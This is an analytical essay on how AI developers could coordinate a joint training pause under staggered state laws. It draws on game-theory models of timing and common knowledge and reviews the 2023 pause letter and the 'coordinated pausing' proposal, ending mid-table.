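Some legal duties are hard to confine to one state. A framework on a company's website can be read in New York as well as in California, and the company has no reason to write a weaker one for other readers. California's deadline for publishing frameworks therefore worked as a national one. New York's legislators also moved towards California's approach, and Governor Kathy Hochul presented the RAISE Act as building on it, so a company that was ready for California had done much of the work for New York.

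For the leading developers, the law mainly made an existing practice enforceable. The EU had imposed the first legal duties to manage severe risks five months earlier, although its rules rely more on documents sent to the regulator than on public ones.

The earliest date acts as the national deadline only for duties that all the state laws share. California's law, which took effect in 2026, does not require companies to report incidents within 72 hours or to commission an audit. Companies may prepare for these stricter duties early, but they can legally wait until the New York and Illinois laws that add them take effect.

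### Does staggering invite waiting?

Whether staggered deadlines encourage developers to delay compliance depends on what differs between the dates. When the dates differ by state, a developer gains little by waiting, because it usually cannot use New York's later date to postpone its California duties. When a duty applies before it can be enforced, developers have more reason to wait, as the missing training summaries suggest. A deadline that legislators may still move can also encourage delay.

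The largest developers seem to have waited less than others. They signed the Code in its first weeks and released major models just after the cut-off for relief. Their size helps explain this, since a regulator is sure to look at them first and they already employ people to do the work. The AI Office's complaint about insufficient documents shows, though, that signing early did not guarantee full compliance. None of this shows that one developer waited for another. The companies mostly responded to the regulator's calendar, whereas theoretical models of developers who decide at different times cover the case where each responds to its rivals.

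Congress could replace the state dates with a single federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the New York and Illinois dates stand unless Congress overrides or a court blocks them. A developer deciding in December 2026 whether to prepare for an Illinois audit therefore faces the same choice European companies did before the Omnibus. If it thinks a federal law is likely before 2028, waiting may cost less than preparing.

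## Models of developers who decide at different times

Staggered decisions help developers act jointly when an early mover can get its rivals to follow, but hinder them when the early mover expects to act alone for too long. Game theorists have proved results of both kinds, depending mainly on the number of players, how quickly they respond, and whether they expect an early mover to reverse its decision.

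### A leader and a follower over 12 months

Suppose the two developers now receive the game's payoffs every month for 12 months. Each gets 4 if both pause training and 2 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 3. A pauses at the start, and B follows *k* months later.

If A pauses first and B follows after *k* months, A earns nothing for those *k* months and 4 a month for the remaining 12 − *k*, for a total of 48 − 4*k*. A would earn 24 if nobody paused, so it does better by pausing first if *k* is below 6. If B follows after two months, A ends the year with 40. If B takes eight months, A ends with 16 and would have done better to keep training.

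The calculation assumes that B sees the pause, so *k* has to include the detection lag as well as the time B needs to stop. Models of AI firms with hidden progress drop this assumption. The calculation also assumes that A's pause lasts and that B prefers to follow. B has that preference here, but in the prisoner's dilemma B would never follow.

A may also doubt whether B will respond at all. Suppose B either follows after one month or never does. If A had to stay paused all year, it would need to be about 55% sure that B would follow to justify pausing. If A could give up after two months without a response, it would lose only 4 from a failed attempt, and a 17% chance of B following would be enough.

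Even when a developer gains by going first, it gains more by going second. If B joins *k* months after A, it earns 3 a month until then and 4 a month afterwards, for a total of 48 − *k* over the year. With a three-month gap, B earns 45 and A earns 36, so each developer would rather the other went first.

### A crowd with random chances to stop

The best-known model of staggered decisions predicts a single outcome, which can be the worse one. *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) models a very large number of workers choosing between two industries, one of which becomes more productive as more people join it. The model also fits a large number of developers choosing whether to pause training, if pausing benefits each of them more when more of them do it.

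Each player can change its choice only at random moments, which arrive independently for each player at a constant average rate. Economists call such delays Calvo frictions, after Guillermo Calvo, who used them in 1983 to model companies that change their prices at different times.

Payoffs also depend on an outside condition, called the fundamental, which everyone can see and which keeps changing at random. Here it is *z*, the amount by which danger lowers a developer's monthly payoff from continuing. If a share *L* of the crowd has paused, pausing earns 4*L* and continuing earns 2 + *L* − *z*, so pausing is better by 3*L* − 2 + *z*.

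If *z* never changed, there would be three cases:

- When *z* is above 2, pausing is better even for a developer that pauses alone.
- When *z* is below −1, continuing is better even if everyone else has paused.
- Between −1 and 2, a crowd that is training can go on training forever, and a crowd that has paused can stay paused.

Random changes in *z* remove the ambiguity in the middle. Suppose nobody has paused and *z* is 1.99. A developer that gets a chance to choose now will be stuck with its choice for a while. In that time *z* may easily pass 2, after which others will start to pause whatever they expect of each other. Pausing is therefore already the better choice at 1.99. A developer at 1.98 then has to expect others to pause at 1.99, so it pauses too, and the same reasoning applies at lower and lower values of *z*. A matching argument applies upwards from −1.

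Frankel and Pauzner proved that the two arguments stop at the same level of danger. If they stopped at different levels, developers at the two stopping points would expect the same pattern of switching around them, but the one at the higher level would face more danger throughout. That developer would always have more reason to pause, so the two could not both be indifferent between pausing and continuing, as the arguments require. There is therefore a single threshold of danger for each share of developers already paused.

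When chances to switch come very often, the threshold is the level of *z* at which pausing and continuing have the same average payoff over all shares *L* from 0 to 1. The average of 3*L* − 2 is −0.5, so developers start pausing when *z* passes 0.5. At *z* = 0, the original game, they all continue, which is also the risk-dominant choice in the two-developer game. They would all be better off pausing together, but this cannot happen in the model.

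When developers get fewer chances to switch between training and pausing, their choices depend more on what most developers are already doing. Suppose developers discount future payoffs by 20% a year and the danger changes slowly. If a chance to switch comes every three months on average, developers who are mostly training start to pause when the danger reaches about 0.54, and developers who have mostly paused resume when it falls to about 0.46. With one chance every five years, these thresholds become 1 and 0. Between the two thresholds, developers continue doing whatever most of them are doing.

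Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira (2020), in *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions*, reviewed models of this kind and found that people using a poor network can be right to stay on it, because the losses during the move outweigh the later gains. In their network model, users leave too soon. With the payoffs here, developers switch too late, because joint pausing beats joint training whenever *z* is above −2, long before they would switch.

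The proof requires some levels of danger high enough that a developer would pause whatever the others did, and some low enough that it would continue whatever they did. It also requires danger to change often and in small steps, at least some of the time. If danger changed only in rare leaps, developers just below the threshold for pausing could keep training until the next leap, and the argument would not extend to lower levels of danger. Frankel and Pauzner add that players must agree on fine details, including how the shocks behave. This condition is hard for AI developers to meet because they disagree openly about how dangerous their work is.

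### Why scattered timing works like missing information

A public warning normally creates common knowledge, but it may not help developers that cannot act on it straight away. Suppose a regulator announces on 1 March that training has become too dangerous. A developer that last had a chance to stop in February is still doing what seemed best then.

Morris (2014), in *Coordination, timing and common knowledge*, argues that timing frictions affect games played over time much as missing information affects games with a single decision. He calls an event "effectively known" to a player if the player knew of it when they last had a chance to change course. The March warning becomes effectively known to a developer only when it next has such a chance. If developers can't see when their rivals' chances arrive, none of them can be sure that the warning is effectively known to all. Morris attributes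 the results of models with timing frictions to this lack of effective common knowledge of the time.

The comparison is with what economists call global games, in which everyone decides at once but each player has a slightly inaccurate private reading of the danger. A player whose reading is just below the level that would force a pause has to consider that others may have readings above it. As Guimaraes and colleagues explain, the same step-by-step argument then leaves one outcome. In a global game the players act on different readings on the same day, whereas with timing frictions they see the same reading but act on it on different days. (Unsynchronised clocks can upset a joint plan even when every player is free to act.)

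On this account, a common date must be public and fall when every developer can still change its plans. A date of 1 March, announced in January, has little effect on a company whose training run and computing contracts are fixed until May.

### Taking turns when interests match

Staggered decisions can also help players reach the better outcome. Players who choose simultaneously can get stuck in a poor one because none can show that it intends to change. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) models a repeated game in which two players take turns choosing and always receive the same payoff as each other. If they care enough about the future, the best outcome is the only one they can reach in equilibrium.

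The argument works backward from the best outcome. Once both players are there, neither leaves, because leaving would hurt the player who left as much as the other. So if one player has switched to its part of the best outcome, the other gains by joining at its next turn and staying. A patient player that knows this will switch first, accepting a loss for one turn. The result holds for any finite number of players. It also holds when turns arrive at random in the way Frankel and Pauzner assumed, so random timing alone doesn't produce the gloomy result.

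The developers' payoffs don't match as this proof requires, because when only one developer pauses, one gets 0 and the other gets 3. That difference makes distrust self-fulfilling. Suppose A and B decide in alternate months with no fixed end. A pauses in January, but B expects A to resume in March.

- If B joins in February, it earns 4 that month and 0 in March, before it can resume in April.
- If B keeps training, it earns 3 in February and 2 in March.

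B does better by training than by joining the pause. If B had joined, A would face the same calculation in March and would resume training for fear that B would resume in April. Neither developer therefore has a reason to start a pause. If instead both got 0 in any month when only one of them paused, A would get 4 over March and April by staying paused and only 2 by resuming, even if it expected B to resume in April. B could then count on A to stay paused.

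Lagunoff and Matsui also considered games like the developers', where one outcome is best for everyone but other payoffs differ. A 1995 theorem by Prajit Dutta implies that very patient players can then end up almost anywhere. Very impatient players stay in whichever stable outcome they start from. At some intermediate levels of patience, the best outcome can again be the only equilibrium. Lagunoff and Matsui guarantee this if the second-highest payoff is less than 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest. In the developers' game it is 75% of the way (3 on a scale from 0 to 4), so the guarantee doesn't apply, although the best outcome might still be the only equilibrium.

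A deadline can remove the disadvantage of committing first. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues studied players who get chances at random times to revise a planned action before a fixed date, with only the final plans counting. When there are two players and one outcome is best for both, they reach it. A developer that commits early in this setting loses nothing while it waits for its rival. A pause in training could approximate this setup if each developer showed its rival that it was preparing to stop on 1 March but kept training until then.

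The result is less reassuring if A wants to pause training and B wants to pause releases. When players prefer different joint outcomes, which outcome prevails depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise its plan.

### Moves that players can't take back

Waiting for a joint date can cause delay. Suppose A and B both expect to pause together *D* months from now. Each would earn 2 a month until then and 4 a month afterwards, for a total of 48 − 2*D* over 12 months. If A paused today and B followed after *k* months, A would earn nothing for the first *k* months and 48 − 4*k* in total. A therefore does better by pausing today if *k* is less than half of *D*. If each developer would follow the other after one month, neither would wait for a joint date more than two months away. If following took three months, both might wait for up to six.

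Gale (1995), in *Dynamic coordination games*, proved a general version of this result. In his model, each firm can make one irreversible investment at any date, and it pays off only if enough other firms invest too. For any fixed number of firms, the delay before they invest approaches zero as their reaction time does. Once nearly enough firms have invested, the rest follow at once. A firm one step earlier can foresee this and invest to trigger it, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first firm.

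When firms react more slowly, having more of them can mean more delay. Suppose four developers decide monthly, their pauses are permanent, and a developer benefits from pausing only once three have paused. In one equilibrium, they all wait until the third month. A developer that paused in the first month would gain nothing, because the others would still wait until the third. If they decided weekly, the wait would end in the third week. There are also equilibria with no delay, so Gale's result shows that long waits are possible but doesn't predict them. With enough firms, there is an equilibrium in which no firm ever invests.

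When there are many firms, each too small for others to notice, none can set off a chain of followers, and faster reactions don't help. Gale also expected moves that are hidden or seen late to have the same effect as slow reactions, since firms could falsely claim to have invested and others would wait for proof.

Firms do not delay, however, if each period's payoff depends on how many firms have moved by the next period, because a firm then loses nothing by moving one period before its rivals. A subsidy that covered a leader's losses until its rivals followed would have a similar effect.

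Some laboratory evidence supports letting players choose their own timing. *The Effect of Endogenous Timing on Coordination Under Asymmetric Information* (Brindisi and Hyndman, 2011) found that participants did significantly better when they could decide when to move than when they had to move at the same time, mainly because early decisions revealed information. Removing doubt about what the other player would do mattered less.

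### What carries over to a few large developers

| Model | Players | Can they take a move back? | Result of staggered timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankel and Pauzner | A crowd | Yes, at the next random chance | One outcome, sometimes the worse one |
| Lagunoff and Matsui | Any finite number, with matching payoffs | Yes, at the next turn | The best outcome, if players are patient |
| Calcagno and colleagues | Two, with one outcome best for both | Yes, until the deadline | The best outcome |
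| Gale | A finite number | No | Little delay if reactions are fast; long delay possible if they are slow |

Frankel and Pauzner's model assumes a large crowd of players, which is its least realistic assumption for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If one of these three developers pauses, each of the others sees half of its rivals stopped. With payoffs that depend on that share, the monthly loss from joining the pause falls from 2 to 0.5. If there were thousands of developers, one pausing would leave the loss at almost exactly 2. A large developer can therefore lead by pausing first and making its rivals more willing to follow, which no single player in the model can do.

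Independent random chances also describe the timing of developers' decisions poorly. A company is much more likely to stop just before a training run than just after starting one, and an alarming incident can make every developer reconsider in the same week. Something like Calvo's friction still exists between those moments, and the value of *k* depends on the activity. A rival can postpone a release within days but may need months to reach a convenient point to stop training.

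Investment in Gale's model is irreversible, which fits a pause poorly because a developer can usually restart. The developer that pauses first could make restarting harder, for example by renting out its computing capacity for the year. Its rival would then have less reason to fear being left paused alone. But the first developer would also lose the option of giving up after two months. If the rival would follow either after one month or never, the first developer would again need to be 55% sure of a response, instead of 17%.

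## Clocks, messages and common knowledge of a starting date

If developers cannot see each other pause, a joint start depends on what each knows about the others' plans. It can fail even when they all want it, because of problems with the messages and clocks they use to agree on the date.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above an enemy-held valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured.

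General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends back a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A would have the same doubt about that message.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message never arrives. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. With no messages, B never hears of the plan. So the generals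 never attack, even on a night when every message gets through.

Halpern and Moses explain that the generals fail because they cannot gain common knowledge of the attack. Any plan that guarantees a joint attack makes the attack common knowledge when it happens, and unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. The problem remains even if the second general only has to attack eventually.

The two generals can usually coordinate if they accept a small risk. If the messenger gets through 99 times in 100, A can attack at dawn regardless and B can attack if the message arrives, so they attack together 99% of the time. Since no company can expect certainty about a rival, the generals' problem alone is a weak argument against a joint pause.

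### Confirmations that never settle the matter

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that exchanging messages can also fail to coordinate players who would accept some risk. In his game, only one of two players learns which situation they are in, and their computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until one of the messages is lost.

Suppose training has a 1/2 chance of being dangerous, and only A finds out whether it is. If it is dangerous, the payoffs are those of the original game, so a developer does better by pausing only if it is more than 2/3 sure that its rival will pause. If it isn't, continuing yields 2 and pausing yields 0, whatever the rival does. A's computer sends B a message only if there is danger. B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and each developer sees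 only how many messages its own computer has sent.

If B has received nothing, there is about a 99% chance that there is no danger, so B continues training.

Suppose A knows of the danger and its computer has sent one message without getting a reply. Either the message was lost (1%), or B received it and the reply was lost (99% of 1%, or 0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, with a probability of 1/1.99, or 50.25%. In that case B has received nothing and will continue. The chance that B pauses is therefore at most 49.75%, which is below 2/3, so A continues too.

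B is in the same position after receiving A's first message and confirming it. There is a 50.25% chance that the confirmation was lost, which would leave A with one unanswered message. A continues in that situation, so B does too. The same reasoning then applies to A, then to B again, and so on for any number of messages.

| Developer | Messages sent | What it knows | Chance that its last message went astray |
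|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | There is danger | 50.25% |
| B | 1 | There is danger, and A knows it | 50.25% |
| A | 2 | B knows that there is danger | 50.25% |
| B | 2 | A knows that B knows | 50.25% |
| A | 51 | B has confirmed 50 times | 50.25% |

On average, 99 messages get through before one is lost. By then each developer knows a great deal about what the other knows, but neither pauses. A more reliable network wouldn't help. If only one message in a million were lost, the exchange would last much longer, but each developer would still end it thinking there was a just over 50% chance that its last message had been lost.

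The endless confirmations prevent coordination. Suppose the developers agree that A will send one message and B will not reply. After sending it, A is 99% sure that B knows of the danger, far above the required 2/3. Both can then pause whenever the message gets through. A longer exchange also works if both know in advance which message will be the last, because its sender is 99% sure that it arrived.

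### When the clocks disagree

Even messages that always arrive can leave doubt if nobody knows how long they take. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a message that arrives either at once or after a fixed delay. Suppose A sends B an undated notice on Monday, and it will arrive that day or the next. By Tuesday, A knows that B has it. But B may have received it on Tuesday and may think A sent it that day, in which case A would not be sure it had arrived until Wednesday. A therefore has to wait until Wednesday to know that B knows that A knows that B has the notice. Each further round takes another day, so the notice never becomes common knowledge.

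A can solve this by writing the date on the notice. If the notice says that A sent it on Monday, and both developers use the same calendar, its contents become common knowledge on Tuesday. A shared clock can also create common knowledge without any messages, since at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

Morris (1995), in *Co-operation and Timing*, considered what happens if the players' clocks disagree. In his model, each of *N* players decides at every moment whether to work or shirk. Working always lowers a player's payoff by *c*, and it brings a reward of *k* only while all the players are working. Shirking gives a payoff of zero. Each player's clock starts late by a random amount, up to some maximum. Players see only their own clocks and cannot see whether the others are working.

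- If the clocks agree perfectly, any outcome is possible, from everyone working all the time to nobody ever working.
- If the clocks disagree at all and *k* is less than *N* times *c*, nobody ever works.
- If *k* is at least *N* times *c*, everyone working can be an equilibrium even though the clocks disagree.

(Morris's payoff table counts *k* after subtracting the cost, but his proofs count it before. The conditions here follow the proofs.)

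In the two-developer game, pausing is 1 better than continuing if the rival pauses and 2 worse if it doesn't, so *c* = 2 and *k* = 3. Since *k* is less than 2*c*, neither developer would ever pause. The confidence a developer needs is *c*/*k*, which is 2/3 as before.

Suppose A and B agree to pause at midnight on 1 March, but each one's clock is late by up to a day, with every delay equally likely. When A's clock shows midnight, B's clock is as likely to be behind it as ahead, so the chance that B has already paused is 1/2. A therefore does better by waiting about 4.4 hours, until that chance reaches 2/3. B reasons in the same way, so neither will pause before about 4:24 a.m. on its own clock. But if both wait until then, the chance that B has paused when A's clock shows 4:24 is again only 1/2. Each would rather wait another 4.4 hours, and the same reasoning keeps delaying the start.

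Better clocks would only shorten the steps. If the clocks were at most a second late, each step would last about a fifth of a second, but there would still be infinitely many steps.

Morris's general proof works the same way. It begins with the earliest clock reading at which any player would start work. When a player starts at that reading, the others will have started too only if their clocks have all reached it, so the player's own clock must be the slowest. The chance of that is 1/*N*. If this is less than the confidence the player needs, it would rather start slightly later, so that reading was not the earliest. The same is true of every reading, so no player ever starts.

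The loss from going first can be tiny compared with the gain from a long joint pause. A developer would gladly bind itself in January to stop on 1 March. But without a way to bind itself, it will prefer to wait when 1 March comes.

Raising the payoff from pausing alone would also help. If it were 1 instead of 0, two developers could keep to their date despite the clocks. Three developers would need it to be 1.5, if a pause is worth 4 only when all of them join.

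### Triggers work like bad clocks

Companies' clocks agree closely enough that errors in them are unlikely to upset a pause. Morris describes a more realistic case, in which players have no reason to work until conditions change at an unpredictable moment. Each player learns of the change shortly afterwards, some sooner than others, and the time since a player heard the news serves as its clock.

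A pause tied to a trigger is similar. Suppose three developers each promise to pause a week after learning that some model has crossed a dangerous capability level. When a developer's week is up, it doesn't know whether its rivals heard before or after it did. There is about a 1/3 chance that it heard last and the other two have already paused. If it needs more confidence than that, it will wait, and so will the others.

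Morris adds that the players may still be able to start at a fixed time, regardless of when the news reached them, depending on how likely the change is to have happened by then. For a pause, someone could publicly announce that a model has crossed the level and name the day the pause begins.

Morris is unconvinced here by Rubinstein's argument that players who know enough about each other's knowledge will in practice behave as if they had common knowledge. Real people may stop reasoning after a few steps, but even if every player decided to stop worrying after a certain time on its own clock, each would still have only a 1/*N* chance of being the last to start.

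A stronger reason to doubt the bleak result is that players in the model can't see each other act. Morris himself concludes that, since people do coordinate, their ability to respond to one another must make it possible.

### When near-certainty is enough

Common knowledge is a stricter standard than most joint plans need. In 1989, the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker one called common *p*-belief. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. They showed that when *p* is close to 1, players can reach nearly the same outcomes as with common knowledge.

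Suppose a regulator sends a notice of danger to both developers, each copy has an independent 1% chance of being lost, and neither developer replies. A developer that receives the notice is 99% sure that its rival has it too. So when both have it, each is 99% sure that both do, at least 99% sure that the other is 99% sure of this, and so on at every further level. Both developers can therefore pause on receiving the notice.

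*Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) proves a result of this kind for a mediator who informs both players in the same way. How reliable the messages must be depends on the payoffs. With the developers' payoffs, the result holds if each copy has at most a one-in-three chance of being lost.

The messages in the mail game were just as reliable, yet nobody paused, because each developer expected a reply. When none came, the chance that its last message had been lost rose from 1% to just over 50%. Nobody expects a reply to the regulator's notice, so developers have no new reason for doubt when they hear nothing back.

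Morris's model lacks better communication of this kind. The statement that all the clocks have reached a given time never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* above 1/*N*, or 1/3 with three developers.

It also matters that everyone gets the notice. Morris returned to the mail game in *Faulty Communication* and found that coordination among more than two players can still fail if they meet publicly but never all together. If OpenAI meets Anthropic on Monday and Anthropic meets Google on Tuesday, the three companies may not be able to coordinate as well as they would after one joint meeting.

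### Common knowledge without a shared instant

Taken literally, the traditional definition makes common knowledge almost impossible to create. A new fact becomes common knowledge only if everyone learns at exactly the same instant that it has become common knowledge, which never quite happens. Even two people who shake hands on a deal notice the handshake at slightly different times.

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) define common knowledge without requiring everyone to have it at the same instant. They tie each person's knowledge to an event that the person experiences. For a letter, the sender must know on sending it that the recipient will know on receiving it that the sender knew its content on sending it, and so on without end. If carrier pigeons always arrive, the contents of a note can therefore be common knowledge even though a pigeon takes seven or eight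 hours to deliver it. The sending and the receipt can happen at different times, but in every possible course of events either both must happen or neither.

In their version of the generals' problem, two generals want to attack at sundown and must start preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive in one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. By the traditional definition, the news doesn't become common knowledge before sundown. The generals can still attack together if one starts preparing when the emissary leaves and the other starts when the emissary arrives.

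Developers could use the same arrangement if notice is reliable. They could learn of a pause on different days, prepare at different speeds, and all stop on 1 March. The new definition doesn't help in the mail game, where a message may never arrive, and it doesn't change Morris's result. Players in his model hold back because the first to start loses by working alone, and that loss is the same under any definition of common knowledge.

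### How people respond to public and private news

Experiments show that people treat public news differently from private news, though less strictly than the theory does. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas and colleagues, 2014), participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a potentially higher one, which they earned only if the partner made the same choice. In the online game, one partner was a butcher who could make hot dogs and the other a baker who could make the buns (Harvard Gazette, *Understanding common knowledge*, 2015).

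The researchers varied how participants learned the possible profit. One group heard it privately from a messenger and didn't know whether their partner had. Two groups had shared knowledge, meaning they knew something about what their partner knew, but only to a limited depth. A fourth group heard it over a loudspeaker.

In an interview quoted by New Savanna (2015), Thomas said that roughly 15% of participants tried to work together with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The private-knowledge figure stayed at about 15% when the researchers changed the payouts or the number of people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* instead gives about 10% for private knowledge and just under half for shared knowledge.

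If a rival developer behaved like these participants, it would have a 50% chance of pausing after a private understanding and an 85% chance after a public announcement. Only the second is above 2/3. With three rivals deciding independently, the chance that all three paused after a public announcement would be about 61%, which is too low. These figures come from individuals making quick choices in an online game, so they are a poor guide to what a company's board would do. The gap between public and shared knowledge is more informative than the exact percentages.

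*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) suggests why a loudspeaker is so effective. Participants were given stories in which, for example, two neighbours saw a car crash in front of them. On average, they were 87.7% confident that the characters knew about such a public event, and still 72.5% confident when asked about the characters' beliefs about each other's beliefs six levels deep. People seem to treat an openly witnessed event as known to everyone without working through the levels.

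People sometimes assume common knowledge when it isn't justified. In 23.3% of cases where only one character knew what the other had seen, participants accepted that arbitrarily deep beliefs about each other's knowledge were justified. An executive could make a similar mistake about a private conversation with a rival, and treat a date as settled when the other company does not.

### Public dates, private understandings and hidden acts

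A public announcement can change what people do even when it tells them nothing new. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time. Neither could ever have worked it out if their father had made no announcement or had told each child privately.

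Rival developers may be in a similar position if each privately suspects that the others would accept a starting date. A public announcement would make those suspicions known to all of them.

A private understanding between two chief executives is more fragile. If either calls to ask whether the plan still stands, both may come to expect such calls, and a missed one could then raise doubts. They would be safer agreeing on the date once and treating it as fixed unless someone publicly cancels it, so that neither needs to call to confirm.

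Even a public date works best for an act that others can see. In an interview with Persuasion, the psychologist Steven Pinker gives the example of Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right at a single, widely announced moment. Any driver could see at once whether other cars had changed sides. The Seoul frameworks were almost as easy to check.

A pause in training is much harder to see, and it may not have an exact starting time. Suppose A and B both order their runs to stop on 1 March, but each run takes an unpredictable time, up to a week, to wind down. Neither company can see when the other's machines stop. If both give the order at the same moment, each is equally likely to stop first, so there is only a 1/2 chance that B has already stopped when A stops. If all delays of up to a week are equally likely, A would gain by giving its order about 31 hours after B. B has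 the same reason to delay, so the start slips as it did with the faulty clocks, even though both companies agree on the date.

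## Two pause proposals of 2023, one set by the calendar and one by test results

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, is the best-known call for AI developers to stop together. It asked them all to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. At the end of September, two researchers proposed instead that developers stop whenever one of their models failed a safety test, but neither pause took place.

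The letter asked for a "public and verifiable" pause that included every important developer. If the companies did not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. But training could restart after six months whether or not the rules were finished.

### An immediate start

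Verifying a pause in training requires choosing inspectors, agreeing on what they may see inside each company, and defining which training runs must stop. An immediate start left no time for this. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) suggested using the computation used in a training run as a measure of how powerful the model would be. The institute gave no figure, and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so rivals could only guess at the limit.

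The same FAQs described something close to the coordination game. The institute believed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The letter made the proposal common knowledge, but it did not establish that anyone had accepted it. The prominent early signatories listed in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) included three researchers at DeepMind, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta. With the payoffs used earlier, a developer with four rivals would have needed to be about 90% sure that each of them would stop before it was worth stopping too.

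A start date three months away would have let companies commit publicly, one after another, while they all kept training. It would also have given them time to rush through large training runs before the pause began.

### What the developers did

OpenAI may have met the letter's main demand without agreeing to it. In April, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was waiting for its rivals to stop too, so this was not coordination. Rivals also had no way to check Altman's claim.

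Altman complained that the letter lacked detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). His criticism also holds for the letter's timing. OpenAI had waited six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, so a company with a newly trained model could have spent the whole pause testing it and still released it on schedule.

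In May, Google announced a new model, PaLM 2, and said that a more advanced one, Gemini, was still in training (AIwire, 2023). Training Gemini would have broken the proposed pause only if Gemini was going to be more powerful than GPT-4, which nobody outside Google could judge. A limit set at the level of the leading model also stops that model's developer first, as a trigger usually does.

Meta and Amazon moved resources into AI during the six months of the proposed pause, according to Gizmodo (2023), which compared the pause to a starting gun. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. There is little reason to think the letter caused this acceleration, since companies were already reacting to the success of ChatGPT.

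### Why six months?

The institute conceded in its FAQs that the work it wanted done would take longer than six months, but argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The length therefore suited worries about competition better than it suited the work. In the institute's own precedent, which did not depend on a fixed period, biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California wrote rules under which research could safely continue.

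The words "at least" also left the end of the pause unclear, so on 22 September each developer would again have had to guess what its rivals would do.

In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown. He now wanted safety standards modelled on drug approval, under which a company waits as long as it takes to show that its product is safe. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had also begun to speak of "slowing down" AI, which Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called a subtle reframing of the six-month goal. By 2025 the institute had replaced the fixed length with a condition, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with broad scientific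 consensus on safety and strong public support.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had hurt its authors' credibility with AI developers. That matters because a voluntary pause depends on those developers agreeing to it.

### Stopping when a model fails a test

When the six months ended, Aguirre complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that companies acknowledged the possible need for a pause but would not say when or how it might happen. Nine days later, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed an answer. Both worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

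1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops training and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already released, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
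4. The first developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards. The others strengthen their own safeguards where necessary.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold. This could be stricter than the threshold that started the pause, for example by requiring a wider and harder set of tests.

In a survey of 51 experts cited by Alaga and Schuett, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But people could still disagree about what counts as sufficiently dangerous, and Alaga and Schuett did not propose a threshold. Tests for dangerous capabilities were also immature in 2023. The only ready-to-use ones they knew of measured whether a model sought power.

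### One failed test under four arrangements

Developers can be held to the five steps by public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. Suppose developer A's model fails a test on day 0, and developer B, which is training a similar model, learns of the failure on day 10.

| Arrangement | Who tells B? | Must B stop? | Who decides when to resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Whoever publishes the results | No, but the public may press it to | Each developer for itself |
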